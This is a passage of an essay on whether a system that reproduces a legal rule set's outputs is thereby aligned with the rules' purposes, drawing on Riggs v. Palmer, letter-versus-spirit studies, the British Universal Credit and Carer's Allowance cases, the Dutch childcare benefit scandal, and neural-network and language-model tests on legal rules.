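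The New York Court of Appeals decided *Riggs v. Palmer* against Elmer in 1889. Judge Earl, for the majority, accepted that the statutes taken literally would give Elmer the property, but argued that the legislators could never have intended this. He recommended imagining the lawmaker present and asking whether the law was meant to cover the case, a test very close to Aristotle's. He also relied on the common-law maxim that no one may profit from their own wrong. Judge Gray dissented, writing that the legislature had laid down how a will could be altered and that the criminal courts had already punished Elmer. Taking away the inheritance as well, he argued, would add a penalty that no statute provided.

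Ronald Dworkin made the case famous in his 1967 essay *The Model of Rules*, where he used it to argue against Hart. If law consisted only of rules, Dworkin argued, the judges would have had to let Elmer inherit or admit to changing the law. They did neither, because they treated the maxim as already part of the law. Dworkin called the maxim a principle. Unlike a rule, which either applies to a case or does not, a principle has weight, so a judge may accept it and still decide the other way. The law does sometimes let people profit from a wrong. For example, someone who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough may gain a right to cross it.

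This makes the gap hard to close by adding another rule. A programmer who added "no one may profit from their own wrong" would abolish the trespasser's right of way, among much else. A narrower exception for heirs who kill is easy to write, and many American states have enacted one. But it is also a generalisation and can give the wrong result, for example when a woman kills a husband who has beaten her for years. Britain's Forfeiture Act 1982 lets courts relax their own version of the exception, though not for murderers.

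The case also shows how the argument's first two premises depend on each other. A program encoding the wills statutes would have given Elmer the farm whether the majority or Gray was right about the law. If the majority was right, the encoding would have been wrong about Elmer's case from the start, and the first premise would fail. If Gray was right, the encoding would have been correct, but the law would have required a court to reward a murderer, so the second premise would fail.

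### What people count as breaking a rule

Hart and Fuller both relied on what seemed obvious to them. Psychologists and philosophers have since asked other people about similar cases, including some in which someone violates a rule's wording but not its purpose, or the reverse.

Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, asked 81 American adults to imagine driving on a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour. Of those told they were doing 57, 75 per cent thought this illegal, but none thought they should get a ticket. At 87 miles per hour, 88 per cent thought they should. People may simply forgive small offences, so the researchers then showed photographs of a car parked over a painted line. When the car took up part of another parking space, 97 per cent of participants found a ticket acceptable. Only 52 per cent did when it was just as far over the line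 but next to a wall, where it was in nobody's way.

Their fourth study compared the two kinds of conflict directly. A campus law let cars with a disabled person's licence plate use reserved bays. Some of the 60 participants imagined being disabled but having borrowed a friend's car without the plate. The others imagined having the plate but no disability. Struchiner and colleagues used four rules, including "no shoes in the house". A visitor in brand new shoes breaks only the letter of that rule, while a barefoot visitor with muddy feet defeats only its purpose. Flanagan and colleagues tested whether time to think makes a difference by requiring some of their 359 participants to answer within four seconds and making others wait 15 seconds.

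| Share who found a violation, or thought a ticket was due | Only the letter broken | Only the purpose defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, reserved bays | 57% | 33% |
| Struchiner and colleagues, 200 people, four rules | 62% | 22% |
| Flanagan and colleagues, answers within four seconds | 52% | 43% |
| Flanagan and colleagues, answers after a wait | 67% | 26% |

Garcia and colleagues conclude that breaking the spirit of a law matters most for blame. Their first two studies support this, but in both the driver always broke the letter of the law. In the reserved-bay study, more people accepted a ticket for breaking the letter alone than for breaking the spirit alone, although with so few participants the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Across the results in the table, the letter matters more than the purpose, but the purpose still matters, particularly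 with people in a hurry.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask the question. In a later study by Struchiner and colleagues, participants who gave no separate opinion on whether the person was morally to blame rated the two kinds of case almost equally, at 3.46 and 3.54 on a seven-point scale. Those who gave one rated breaches of the letter at 4.58 and breaches of the purpose at 3.45. Perhaps people who have separately said that someone behaved badly take the question about the rule to be about its words.

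Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found a preference for the letter of a rule over its purpose across 15 countries, in studies with 5,794 participants in total, though its strength varied a good deal. Legal experts favoured the letter more than laypeople did. Pairs of people also played a game that rewarded them for reaching the same verdict without communicating. This strengthened their preference for the literal meaning, which is the easiest for strangers to agree on.

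These results show what people call a violation, but a majority can be wrong about what an official ought to do. The results do undermine the idea that everyone shares one understanding of what a rule requires, and that a perfect copy of the words would capture it. In Struchiner and colleagues' first study, about half of the participants thought that a guide dog broke a ban on dogs, so a program that applied the ban literally would disagree with the other half.

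Language models show a similar mixture. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave such cases, including new ones written after the models' training ended, to 115 people and several models. Both the letter and the purpose affected every model's judgments, but the balance between them varied by model. In one experiment, where older models were told to reflect before answering, Claude 3 found a violation in 98 per cent of the cases where only the letter was broken, compared with 70 per cent for Gemini Pro 1.5. An office that uses a language model to apply its rules therefore shouldn't assume that the answers will follow the letter, or that a different model will interpret the rules the same way.

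### Laws made by compromise

Appealing to a law's purpose assumes that the law has one. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* gives several reasons to doubt this. A legislator may never have thought about the provision in question. Members of a coalition may support the same bill with inconsistent intentions, hide what they want, or leave the details to the courts. They did agree on the text. An official who departs from it in the name of one group's purpose may be giving that group something it failed to win in the vote.

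Suppose four groups of legislators voted for the hospital-visit benefit. The first wanted to relieve poverty and the second to support marriage. The third hoped that patients with visitors would recover sooner and free up beds, and the fourth agreed only on condition that the scheme stayed cheap. An in-patient's wife who lives 70 miles away fails the distance condition. Refusing her disappoints the first three groups but suits the fourth, which may have agreed to the benefit only because people like her were excluded. The objection is strong here, because a program that paid her could be undoing the legislators' bargain.

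Paying the retired surgeon, by contrast, relieves no poverty. He would have visited his wife anyway, so the payment does nothing for the marriage or her recovery, and it costs money. Because the outcome fails every purpose that anyone in the legislature held, we can tell it is a mistake without knowing which purpose was the real one. The same is true of the first encoding of the British Nationality Act's clause on foundlings, which denied citizenship to the children the clause was for. Fuller's truck is less certain. It threatens neither safety nor quiet, but if some supporters of the ban also cared about how the park looked, a large army truck might well defeat their purpose.

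The objection therefore reduces the number of errors fairly attributable to the rule. Suppose that the legislature, for the sake of the fourth group, had funded exactly 380 payments. At least 20 of the 400 people in need would go without under any rule, so no rule could agree with the purpose in more than 98 per cent of cases. But the actual rule would still send 50 payments to people who could afford the trip while 50 people in need who could have received that money went without, and no group's purpose explains those 100 errors.

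### Serving a purpose and offending a value

A system that achieved a rule's purpose in every case might still conflict with a value, because purposes can be bad. Flanagan and colleagues tested how 127 law students in Ireland treat rules with good and bad purposes. Each student read about rules whose makers had either a decent purpose or an immoral one. In one example, a king imposed a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour, either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense.

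The students rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken the rule. When a person followed the rule's wording but defeated its decent purpose, the average rating was 3.96, compared with 1.62 for someone who respected both. When the purpose was immoral, the averages were 2.30 and 1.83, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The students gave weight to the rule-maker's purpose only when they thought it was a good one. By that standard, an engineer who made a program agree more closely with the king's purpose would have achieved nothing of value.

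A good purpose can conflict with a value too. In 1985 Eastleigh Borough Council in England let people of state pension age swim free, to help those whose incomes had fallen on retirement. The rule served that purpose reasonably well, but pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. When Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went swimming, she got in free and he paid 75 pence. He sued, and in 1990 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three to two that the council had unlawfully discriminated on grounds of sex and that its kind motive was no defence.

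The first condition of the hospital-visit benefit uses the same two ages. A program's decisions could agree with the benefit's purpose more often and still make this unfairness worse. If men in their sixties usually had larger pensions than women, a model trained to predict who could afford the trip might learn to require more evidence of need from men at every age. It might pay more of the right people overall while treating a poor man of 70 worse than a woman in the same position.

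## Government rules applied as written that defeated their own aims

The examples so far of a rule failing its purpose have mostly been single or invented cases, but a government that applies a rule by computer can repeat the same failure thousands of times a month. Robodebt did harm on that scale by applying a rule that Australia's Parliament had never enacted. Officials in Britain and the Netherlands have done similar harm by applying enacted rules as they, and often the courts, understood them at the time.

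### Two wages in one month

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age, including those in low-paid jobs. Ministers designed it to make work pay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) recalculates each award monthly. Each monthly "assessment period" begins on the day of the month when the person first claimed. Under regulation 54 of the Universal Credit Regulations 2013, the calculation of earnings is "to be based on the actual amounts received in that period".

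The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes the case of Danielle Johnson, a single mother who worked as a school dinner lady. She earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day. Because she had claimed on 31 August 2017, her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. When a month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, her wage arrived early and fell into the previous period, which often already contained a wage. The next period might then contain none.

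This cost her money because of the work allowance, the amount that a parent can earn before the benefit starts to fall. In 2018 her allowance was £192 per period, and each pound above it reduced her award by 63 pence:

reduction = 0.63 × (earnings − £192)

If her maximum award is rounded to £950, the results are as follows.

| Wages in the period | Earnings counted | Reduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
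| None | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |
| One | £472 | £176.40 | £773.60 |
| Two | £944 | £473.76 | £476.24 |

Two periods with one wage each reduced Johnson's benefit by £352.80 in total, but a period with two wages followed by one with none reduced it by £473.76. The difference of £120.96 is 63 per cent of one work allowance. She never got it back, because an allowance she couldn't use in a period without wages did not carry over. Four periods in the 2018 calendar had no wage, so the loss for the year was about £484. Johnson put it at £500 and said she needed the money for her daughter's basic needs.

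The swings also harmed claimants. DWP paid each award after the assessment period had ended, so Johnson might get £476 one month and £950 the next, although her job and rent had not changed. She went into overdraft and paid bank charges. Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant who joined the case, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent. Claire Woods turned down a promotion because receiving the higher wage twice in one assessment period would have left her with no award. She later gave up a route into occupational therapy for work at a livestock auction and a café, where the pay dates suited her assessment period. Her sister, who also claimed Universal Credit, avoided this problem because her assessment periods began on the 15th.

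The court heard that the problem might affect 85,000 claimants. The benefit was meant to encourage work, but it gave them a reason to refuse jobs with certain paydays.

### What the regulation meant and whether ministers could leave it alone

The four women who sued had argued that the rule's effect was irrational. The Divisional Court (2019), which heard the case first, thought it had to settle the meaning of regulation 54 first. It noted that earnings had to be "based on" the amounts received, which need not mean equal to them. It concluded that DWP should make an adjustment when two wages in one period clearly belonged to different months. On that reading, the computer had been misapplying the regulation.

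The Court of Appeal disagreed in June 2020, "with some reluctance". Regulation 54 also covers a builder who takes payment before starting a job and a salesperson whose bonus rewards six months of work. If DWP had to match every payment to the period in which someone earned it, officials would have no basis in the wording for deciding when to stop. Lady Justice Rose read "based on" more narrowly, as allowing for particular adjustments that other regulations require, such as leaving out certain expenses. The program had therefore counted Johnson's wages as the regulation required.

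The women won anyway. Rose asked whether any reasonable minister would have left the regulation without an exception for monthly wages that arrive early because the banks are closed. The legal test for irrationality is hard to meet, and the court accepted that a government may choose a simple rule that covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should. But the government's barrister conceded that the effect on these women was arbitrary and served no policy. The effect was also predictable years ahead and recurred several times a year for the same people. They couldn't avoid it by closing a claim and opening another, because DWP would keep the old dates unless they went without the benefit for more than six months.

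The court declared the calculation unlawful for people in this position. Lord Justice Underhill added that hard results in a few individual cases would not have made it unlawful. He did not believe Parliament had given ministers power to make regulations that produced such arbitrary and harmful results. Although the program matched the regulation, the regulation did not serve the aims of the Act that authorised it.

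### How the government used automation in its defence

DWP argued that regulation 54 had to be simple because a computer, not an official, would calculate millions of awards. Rose accepted this as an argument about the regulation's meaning, holding that if the drafters wanted an automated process, a court could consider that aim when interpreting their words. The regulation therefore matched the software partly because the court read it as a rule designed for software, so the match is poor evidence that either served claimants well.

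The same argument did not justify DWP's refusal to add an exception. Its witnesses said that the system had already cost £1.3 billion and that changing assessment periods would mean rebuilding the calculator for hundreds of millions of pounds. A second estimate put the minimum at about £7.35 million. Correcting a case by hand would take an official an hour and a half. Rose didn't accept that the program was so rigid. Weekends and bank holidays are known in advance, and a program could recognise two similar wages in one period and move the second to the next. Ministers had amended the regulations many times without, in her words, "fatally upsetting the computer".

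The tax authority had already told employers in its guidance to report the contractual payday even when they paid early. If Johnson's employer and others had done so, the problem would have disappeared for people whose contractual payday was the last day of the month, though perhaps not for those whose payday was the last working day.

An official who applied regulation 54 by hand would have reached the same double-counted figures as the computer system. Jed Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, calls the double counting an arbitrary consequence of that system's design. This is true of how it arose, since the wish to automate shaped the whole scheme.

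The government told the House of Commons in *Universal Credit* (2020) that it would not appeal. According to the UK Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, a minister put forward new regulations on 20 October 2020 that let DWP move a wage to another assessment period, and they took effect on 16 November. Reynolds (2020) asked ministers in a written question, *Universal Credit*, about compensation for money already lost. The answer described only what would happen "in future".

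### Full repayment for a partial fault

The Dutch childcare benefit is meant to help parents take paid work by covering part of their childcare costs. Parents must pay the rest. After the scheme began in 2005, the benefits branch of the tax office paid large advances with little checking. From about 2009 it systematically asked parents to prove they had paid the full costs of a year's care. If they could prove only part, it demanded the whole year's benefit back.

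The Childcare Act did not specify what should happen to a parent who had met only some of the conditions. The tax office decided that such a parent was entitled to nothing, and the country's highest administrative court for these cases, a division of the Council of State (Raad van State), accepted that reading in 2011. The court later examined its own conduct in the Council's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021) ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases"). *Lessen* describes early appeals in which parents had fallen far short of the conditions, including one set of parents who could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 they had received.

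Over the years, parents had to repay the full amount for increasingly small faults. In one appeal that the court decided in October 2019, the parents had received €15,937 for 2014 and could not account for €2,174.30 of it, or about 14 per cent. The all-or-nothing rule required them to repay all of it. Critics often cite a parent who had to repay thousands over a missing €190, though the court's working group qualifies that example.

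There were serious arguments for the strict reading. A parent who never paid the personal share was getting free childcare, which the legislature had not intended. The tax office argued that if it recovered only the unpaid share, parents would have no financial reason to pay it. The government had also rejected advice to put a hardship clause in the law, and the lower house had voted down amendments to add one. From 2013 to 2015, after reports of fraud, members of parliament complained that enforcement was too lenient.

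Bolhuis (2021), in *Mens of computer* ("Human or computer"), reports that most administrative judges saw little room to depart from the strict rule, even when they thought the outcome was disproportionate, but a small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, did so. The Rotterdam judges explained their view in a letter and discussed it with judges of the higher court in February 2014, but the higher court never answered the letter. Its members debated the rule again that year and in 2016 and kept it, while helping the parties to settle about a hundred cases. The review concludes that these settlements gave some parents a fair result but probably distracted the court from changing the rule for everyone.

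On 23 October 2019 the court reinterpreted the same provisions to require the tax office to weigh the size of a fault against the size of the repayment. Dutch judges could not have used a general principle of proportionality to override the clear words of an Act, so they needed the new interpretation to reach the fairer result.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the December 2020 report of a parliamentary inquiry, concluded that the court should have set the Act aside under general principles of good administration. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, the head of the division, replied in *Tussen wet en recht* ("Between statute and justice", 2021). He explained the 2011 ruling by the text of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time, but agreed that the court had kept to its strict approach for too long. The review that followed in November 2021 contains an apology to the parents. The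 tax office had also used nationality in its risk profiles, a separate wrong that a more lenient repayment rule would not have corrected.

### Compensation for Dutch parents in 2026

By September 2026 officials had completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases and were working on claims for additional damage, according to the government's progress report on 1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026). The government aims to finish by the end of 2027, but Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that it may miss that date. A foundation handling one of the compensation routes completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675.

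Parliament is considering a bill that would set out the steps and deadlines more clearly (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). The state may also owe more than it has planned for. On 25 November a court in The Hague published a judgment that holds the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have asked the government about the ruling (2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

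The compensation rules also covered the wrong people. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Sources who had worked closely on the assessments told the paper that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid them €30,000 or more each. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for people whom the tax office had wronged. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

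### Losing a whole allowance over one pound

Carer's Allowance is a weekly British benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone. A carer who earns more than a fixed limit loses the whole benefit. Suppose the allowance is £80 a week and the limit is £150, which are close to the 2024 figures. A carer whose weekly earnings rise from £150 to £151 then loses the full £80.

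If DWP takes a year to notice, the carer earning £151 a week owes 52 × £80, or £4,160, for earning £52 over the limit. A reduction of 63 pence in the pound, like the one in Universal Credit, would have cost that carer about £33. The limit presumably exists to reserve the money for people whose caring keeps them from earning much, but the carer on £151 is in practically the same position as one on £150.

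Irregular earnings cause a different problem. A carer who earns £100 and £190 in alternate weeks averages £145, which is below the limit, but a week-by-week calculation would take away the allowance every second week, a loss of £2,080 over a year. Whether the carer is entitled to the allowance in the higher-paid weeks depends on when the law allows averaging. Public Sector Executive's *New review to support thousands of carers with debts* reports that the official guidance on averaging was unclear and did not accurately reflect the law between April 2015 and September 2025. Some carers had debts because officials had not averaged their earnings correctly, whereas in Robodebt averaging created false debts.

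Sayce (2025) examined these debts for the government in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*. The minister Stephen Timms (2025) published the review with the government's response on 25 November 2025. Ministers accepted 38 of the review's 40 recommendations. According to DWP's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, the department is reassessing overpayments from 10 April 2015 to 2 September 2025, and some carers may get refunds.

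Correct averaging could clear the debt of the carer with alternating wages, but it would not help someone who earns £151 every week, because their average is also £151. Their debt comes from the limit itself, so software that enforces the limit perfectly will keep producing such debts.

### Was the system ever faithful to the law?

A lawyer might object that several of these systems never applied the law, because a court that rejects a reading normally states what the law has been all along. On that view, the Dutch tax office misapplied the Childcare Act from the beginning, so its demands, like Robodebt, were mistakes about the law. They would then be evidence against the premise that the rule set states the law, but not against the premise that the law serves its values.

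British courts do recognise such a principle, and the Upper Tribunal's decision in *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023) shows how far it reached in the Universal Credit case. A hospital records assistant claimed Universal Credit in January 2020. In each of four assessment periods, DWP counted two of her wage payments and awarded her nothing. DWP argued that the old regulations remained the law until they were amended that November. Judge Wright held that the old calculation was already unlawful for people in the claimant's position when DWP made its decisions.

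But the fault in *Johnson* was the failure to amend the regulations once the problem had become apparent, which it had by April 2018 at the latest. Wright did not date the unlawfulness back to 2013, when ministers made the regulations. Anyone caught by the pay-date problem in the scheme's first years would have lost a work allowance in the same way, under a regulation that was apparently still lawful. The objection fails for those years, because the program followed a valid rule that still defeated its own aim.

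The tribunal could not calculate what the records assistant should have received, because the old method was unlawful and the new regulations did not cover earlier periods. Wright therefore sent the decisions back for the minister to find a lawful basis. Even a tester who had foreseen the ruling would have known only that nil was unlawful, and would have had no correct figure to compare with the program's output.

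The verdict on the original program would have changed repeatedly, though its arithmetic stayed the same.

| Date | Authority | Treatment of two wages in one period | Verdict on the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2019 | DWP | Count both | Correct |
| January 2019 | Divisional Court | Adjust if they belong to different months | Wrong |
| June 2020 | Court of Appeal | The regulation counts both, but keeping it without an exception is unlawful | Matches the regulation, but unlawful |
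| November 2020 | Amended regulations | DWP can move one wage, in new periods only | Out of date |
| February 2023 | Upper Tribunal | Counting both was unlawful by April 2018 at the latest | Unlawful, with no replacement figure for old periods |

In the Dutch case, a careful tester in 2015 would have taken the expected answers from the highest court that had ruled on the point. That court had approved full repayment, so the tax office's decisions would have passed. A tester who used the Rotterdam judges' reading would have failed the same decisions. Neither tester could have learned from the outputs which reading was right, because each had to choose a reading before the test.

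Hindsight has not fully settled whether the old reading was wrong. The court's review found that most legal scholars who wrote about it after 2019 thought it was, but a minority defended it. The 2019 reading prevails because of the court's authority, and the court had the same authority in 2015, when it backed the opposite reading. The court's ability to correct the past matters a great deal to the parents, and the 2019 rulings expressly left room for reopening older cases. But nobody could have used a later correction to judge the system while it was sending out the demands.

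The objection also creates a problem for anyone who wants to infer alignment from matching outputs. It treats bad results as misreadings of the law, so that the law itself can still be said to serve its values. If that is right, nobody can be confident that a rule set states the law until the last court has ruled, and the Dutch court took eight years to change its mind. The objection also does not explain the case of the carer on £151 a week, where the harsh result comes from the limit itself and not from a misreading of it.

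## What matching a rule set's outputs does and does not show

Even if a rule set states the law correctly and the law serves its values in every case, closely matching the rules on tests shows that a system is aligned only if two more premises hold. The first is that the system also matches the rules outside the tests. The second is that alignment consists entirely in acting as the values require.

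### How many rule sets fit the same answers

Dutch tort law determines when someone who has wronged another person must pay for the damage. Steging and colleagues turned two articles of the civil code into a formula with ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether there was any damage and whether the person's act caused it. These facts can combine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) ways, and the formula gives a duty to pay in 112 of them.

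One of their training sets covered 362 of the 1,024 cases. A model could agree with the formula on all 362 and still give either answer in each of the other 662, so 2⁶⁶² different rule sets fit the evidence perfectly. That is about 10¹⁹⁹. For N possible cases, of which a tester has checked m:

number of rule sets that fit = 2^(N − m)

Even one untested case can matter. Suppose that whether someone must pay depended only on fault and damage, and that a tester tried every combination except damage without fault. "Pay if there was fault and damage" and "pay if there was damage" would pass the same tests, but the second rule makes blameless people pay.

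Counting rule sets exaggerates the danger, though, because almost all of the 2⁶⁶² are arbitrary lists of answers that no practical learning method is likely to produce. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations, which left 2⁶⁴ functions that fit. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the other 64 combinations. Neural networks did much better, provided the function they had to learn was fairly simple.

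The reason is that a network with random settings is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. If K(f) estimates how long a description the function f needs, the probability of getting f falls off roughly like this, where a and b are constants:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so without a bias toward simple functions, a network would be far more likely to learn a complex function than a simple one. When Mingard and colleagues chose starting settings that weakened this bias, the networks made more mistakes on simple targets.

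The Dutch tort networks also did far better than chance. After training on the smaller set, they were right in about 96 to 98 per cent of all 1,024 cases. If they made no mistakes on the 362 cases they had seen, they were right in about 94 to 97 per cent of the other 662. But those 662 may have been easy. The training set had 500 entries, including repeats, and half of them were cases with a duty to pay. Only 112 of the 1,024 cases have such a duty, and 362 is exactly 112 plus the 250 entries without one. The training set therefore apparently included every case with a duty, so the right answer in all the unseen cases would have been "no".

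If a network matches a law's outputs on test cases, that is evidence that it will match them on other cases, especially when the law is simple. But a bias towards simple rules can favour a rule simpler than the correct one. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, networks with a strong simplicity bias most often settled on a function simpler than the target, and did badly on very complex targets. Statutes are full of conditions and exceptions, and a network with this bias may miss some of them, because leaving one out usually makes a rule simpler.

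### Ninety-nine per cent without two of the conditions

Bench-Capon's 1993 experiment with the hospital-visit benefit is an early example of this kind of omission. The networks learned from 2,400 invented claimants, half of whom qualified. Each claimant had 64 recorded features, 52 of them irrelevant to the benefit. On new claimants generated in the same way, the networks scored about 99 per cent. But when Bench-Capon tested them on cases in which every condition except one certainly held, he found that they had not learned the conditions about age and distance.

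Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with modern software and measured the failure more exactly. In their age test, claimants differ in age and sex but meet every other condition. In the distance test, they differ in distance and type of patient instead. In a "near-miss" test, half the claimants qualify and the rest fail exactly one condition. The table gives one network design's percentage of correct decisions for each kind of training data. Other designs scored similarly.

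| Training data | Ordinary test | Near-miss test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary claimants | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary claimants | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 near-miss claimants | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 near-miss claimants | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The ordinary test was easy because its unsuccessful claimants failed an average of 4.1 of the six conditions. A 40-year-old woman in that data probably also had too much capital or was not married to the patient, so a network could correctly refuse her without using her age. In Bench-Capon's data, four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95 per cent of claimants correctly.

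The near-miss score suggests that the networks also applied those four conditions imperfectly. A program that applied the four correctly and ignored the other two would wrongly pay a third of the near misses. Near misses make up half of that test, so the program would score about 83 per cent, but the networks scored 72 per cent.

A real benefits office would probably see many applicants who narrowly fail to qualify, since people who aren't married to a patient have little reason to claim the cost of visiting a spouse. A test on random people would then make the network look far more reliable than it would be in that office. The network might do well on the test and still pay a 50-year-old who met every condition except age.

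Training on about twenty times as many ordinary claimants helped, but the networks still scored under 70 per cent on the age and distance tests. Replacing the 2,400 ordinary claimants with 2,400 near misses raised those scores to about 86 per cent, because a network can't classify near misses well unless it uses every condition. Combining more claimants with near misses worked best.

The networks could learn the two conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed everything else from the task, the networks scored at least 98 per cent on both tests, even with ordinary training data. In the full task, ignoring age and distance had barely reduced their accuracy.

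Even a network that uses a condition may apply the wrong threshold. After training on near misses, Bench-Capon's networks treated women as pensioners from about 45 and men from about 50, instead of 60 and 65. In the replication, which used 50,000 near misses, the networks learned the correct ages. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, who ran the replication, later used software tools that estimate how strongly each input affects a decision, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*. These estimates can show that age matters, but someone still has to check whether the threshold is 45 or 60.

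### People who should not have to pay

The replication also included the tort formula, which comes from real Dutch law. Under that law, a person has to pay only if the wrongful act is attributable to them through fault, under a statute or by common opinion. Steging and colleagues built a test of 128 cases in which all the other conditions held. In 16 of them, none of the three grounds was present, so the person owed nothing.

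After training on the smaller set, the networks got every attributable case right but, according to Steging and colleagues, wrongly required payment in 87.5 per cent of the 16 others. That does not quite fit the accuracies of 91 to 94 per cent they report for the same test, which imply mistakes in roughly half to three-quarters of those 16 cases. Either way, the networks often required people to pay for acts that were not legally attributable to them.

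Even if a network got all 16 cases wrong, its overall score across the 1,024 cases would fall by only 1.6 percentage points. An insurer might tolerate these errors if the 16 cases were rare in practice, but a person who wrongly had to pay would have no reason to.

### Tests on language models

These were small networks on artificial problems, and today's language models are far more capable. Researchers still test them similarly, by changing one thing in a case and checking whether the answer changes when it should. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese criminal cases. Changing a deliberate act to a careless one may properly change the verdict, but changing the defendant's wealth or rewording the facts should not. The paper finds that existing legal models often react to irrelevant changes and confuse similar offences.

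One of their measures counts how often the model's answer changes after a legally important fact changes. Such a test can miss errors, because a model that switches from one wrong offence to another would get full marks. The team therefore also checks whether the model chose the correct statute.

Unlike Bench-Capon's networks, a language model can also explain its decision, which would make testing easier if the explanations were reliable. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether they are on seven openly available models by keeping the facts of a case the same and changing the legal authority. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. A model should probably find a violation of the right to private life but not of the ban on torture.

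When told to name the relevant authority, the models named the right one in 67 to 100 per cent of answers. Changing the authority changed the verdict in 43 to 50 per cent of contract cases, and in 30 to 77 per cent of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court. Some of the unchanged verdicts were correct, since the same facts can violate two articles or neither. But in 12 of the contract cases the correct answer changed with the stated obligation, and the models changed their verdict in only six to eight of those.

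The samples were small, and even the largest of the seven models is well behind the best current ones. Stronger models seem much better at finding the considerations that matter. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), when frontier models write marking guides for moral cases, they include 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in guides written by people, and at least twice as many distinct relevant considerations in total. However, in *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that although the models they tested beat non-expert humans on standard moral examples, several did worse when the relevant facts were mixed in with irrelevant ones.

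### Recovering the rules without their purpose

Suppose better training produces a model that applies all six conditions of the hospital-visit benefit exactly. An auditor could predict the model's decision on any claim but could not tell from those decisions whether it had learned why the benefit exists.

The conditions do contain clues to their purpose. A ceiling on capital suggests that the legislature cared about need. But the answers follow from the conditions alone, so once the conditions are known, further answers provide no more evidence about the purpose. If R is the rule set, D is any number of claims decided under it, and A and B are two possible purposes, then:

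Pr(A | R, D) / Pr(B | R, D) = Pr(A | R) / Pr(B | R)

A million correctly decided claims leave the odds between A and B exactly where the six conditions left them.

The difference between the two purposes would matter if the department wanted advice on changing the rules. For example, a widower in hospital might have a 62-year-old daughter who meets every condition except marriage to the patient. There is a good case for extending the benefit to her if it exists to comfort patients, but not if it exists to support marriages. The present rules refuse her either way, so every claim on file is consistent with both purposes.

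Kepler described the paths of the planets, and Newton later found a law of force that explained those paths and much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that learned to predict planetary orbits accurately. When researchers trained it further to report the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of force. The problem is worse for legal rules in one respect, because legislators with quite different aims can vote for the same six conditions, whereas orbits are strong evidence for a particular law of force.

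A modern language model might still infer the benefit's purpose correctly, because its training included a lot of writing about pensions, hospitals and families. That knowledge would be useful, but it doesn't come from matching the rules. Two models could give the same result on every claim even if only one of them could produce a sensible answer about the daughter.

### When scores based on rules do track their objectives

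Rules can still be a very good guide to their purpose when experts write them with a clear purpose in mind. The best evidence comes from *Chain of Alignment* by Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), who wanted to judge how well language models answer questions about mental health.

About 600 members of the American public and seven mental health experts first agreed on objectives, including good outcomes to bring about, bad ones to avoid and values to respect. At least 96 per cent of the public participants supported each set of objectives. The experts then helped write 9 to 27 rules for each of three kinds of question and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight, *w*, is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over the objectives.

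To score an answer, a language model graded it on each rule from −1 (breaks the rule) to 1 (follows it). If *g* is that grade, the total is a weighted average:

score = Σ(w × g) / Σw

For example, an answer that follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.5.

Experts also judged 65 answers directly against the objectives. The correlation between their judgments and the rule-based scores was 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. When an answer the experts considered aligned with the objectives is compared with one they did not, the aligned answer has the higher rule-based score about 96 per cent of the time.

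This is a strong result, even for a small sample. With 65 independent answers, the true correlation would probably lie between about 0.75 and 0.90. The result counts against the view that written rules can't capture what a good answer does for a person in distress. It also suggests that an organisation could use rules to check thousands of answers that no panel of experts would have time to read.

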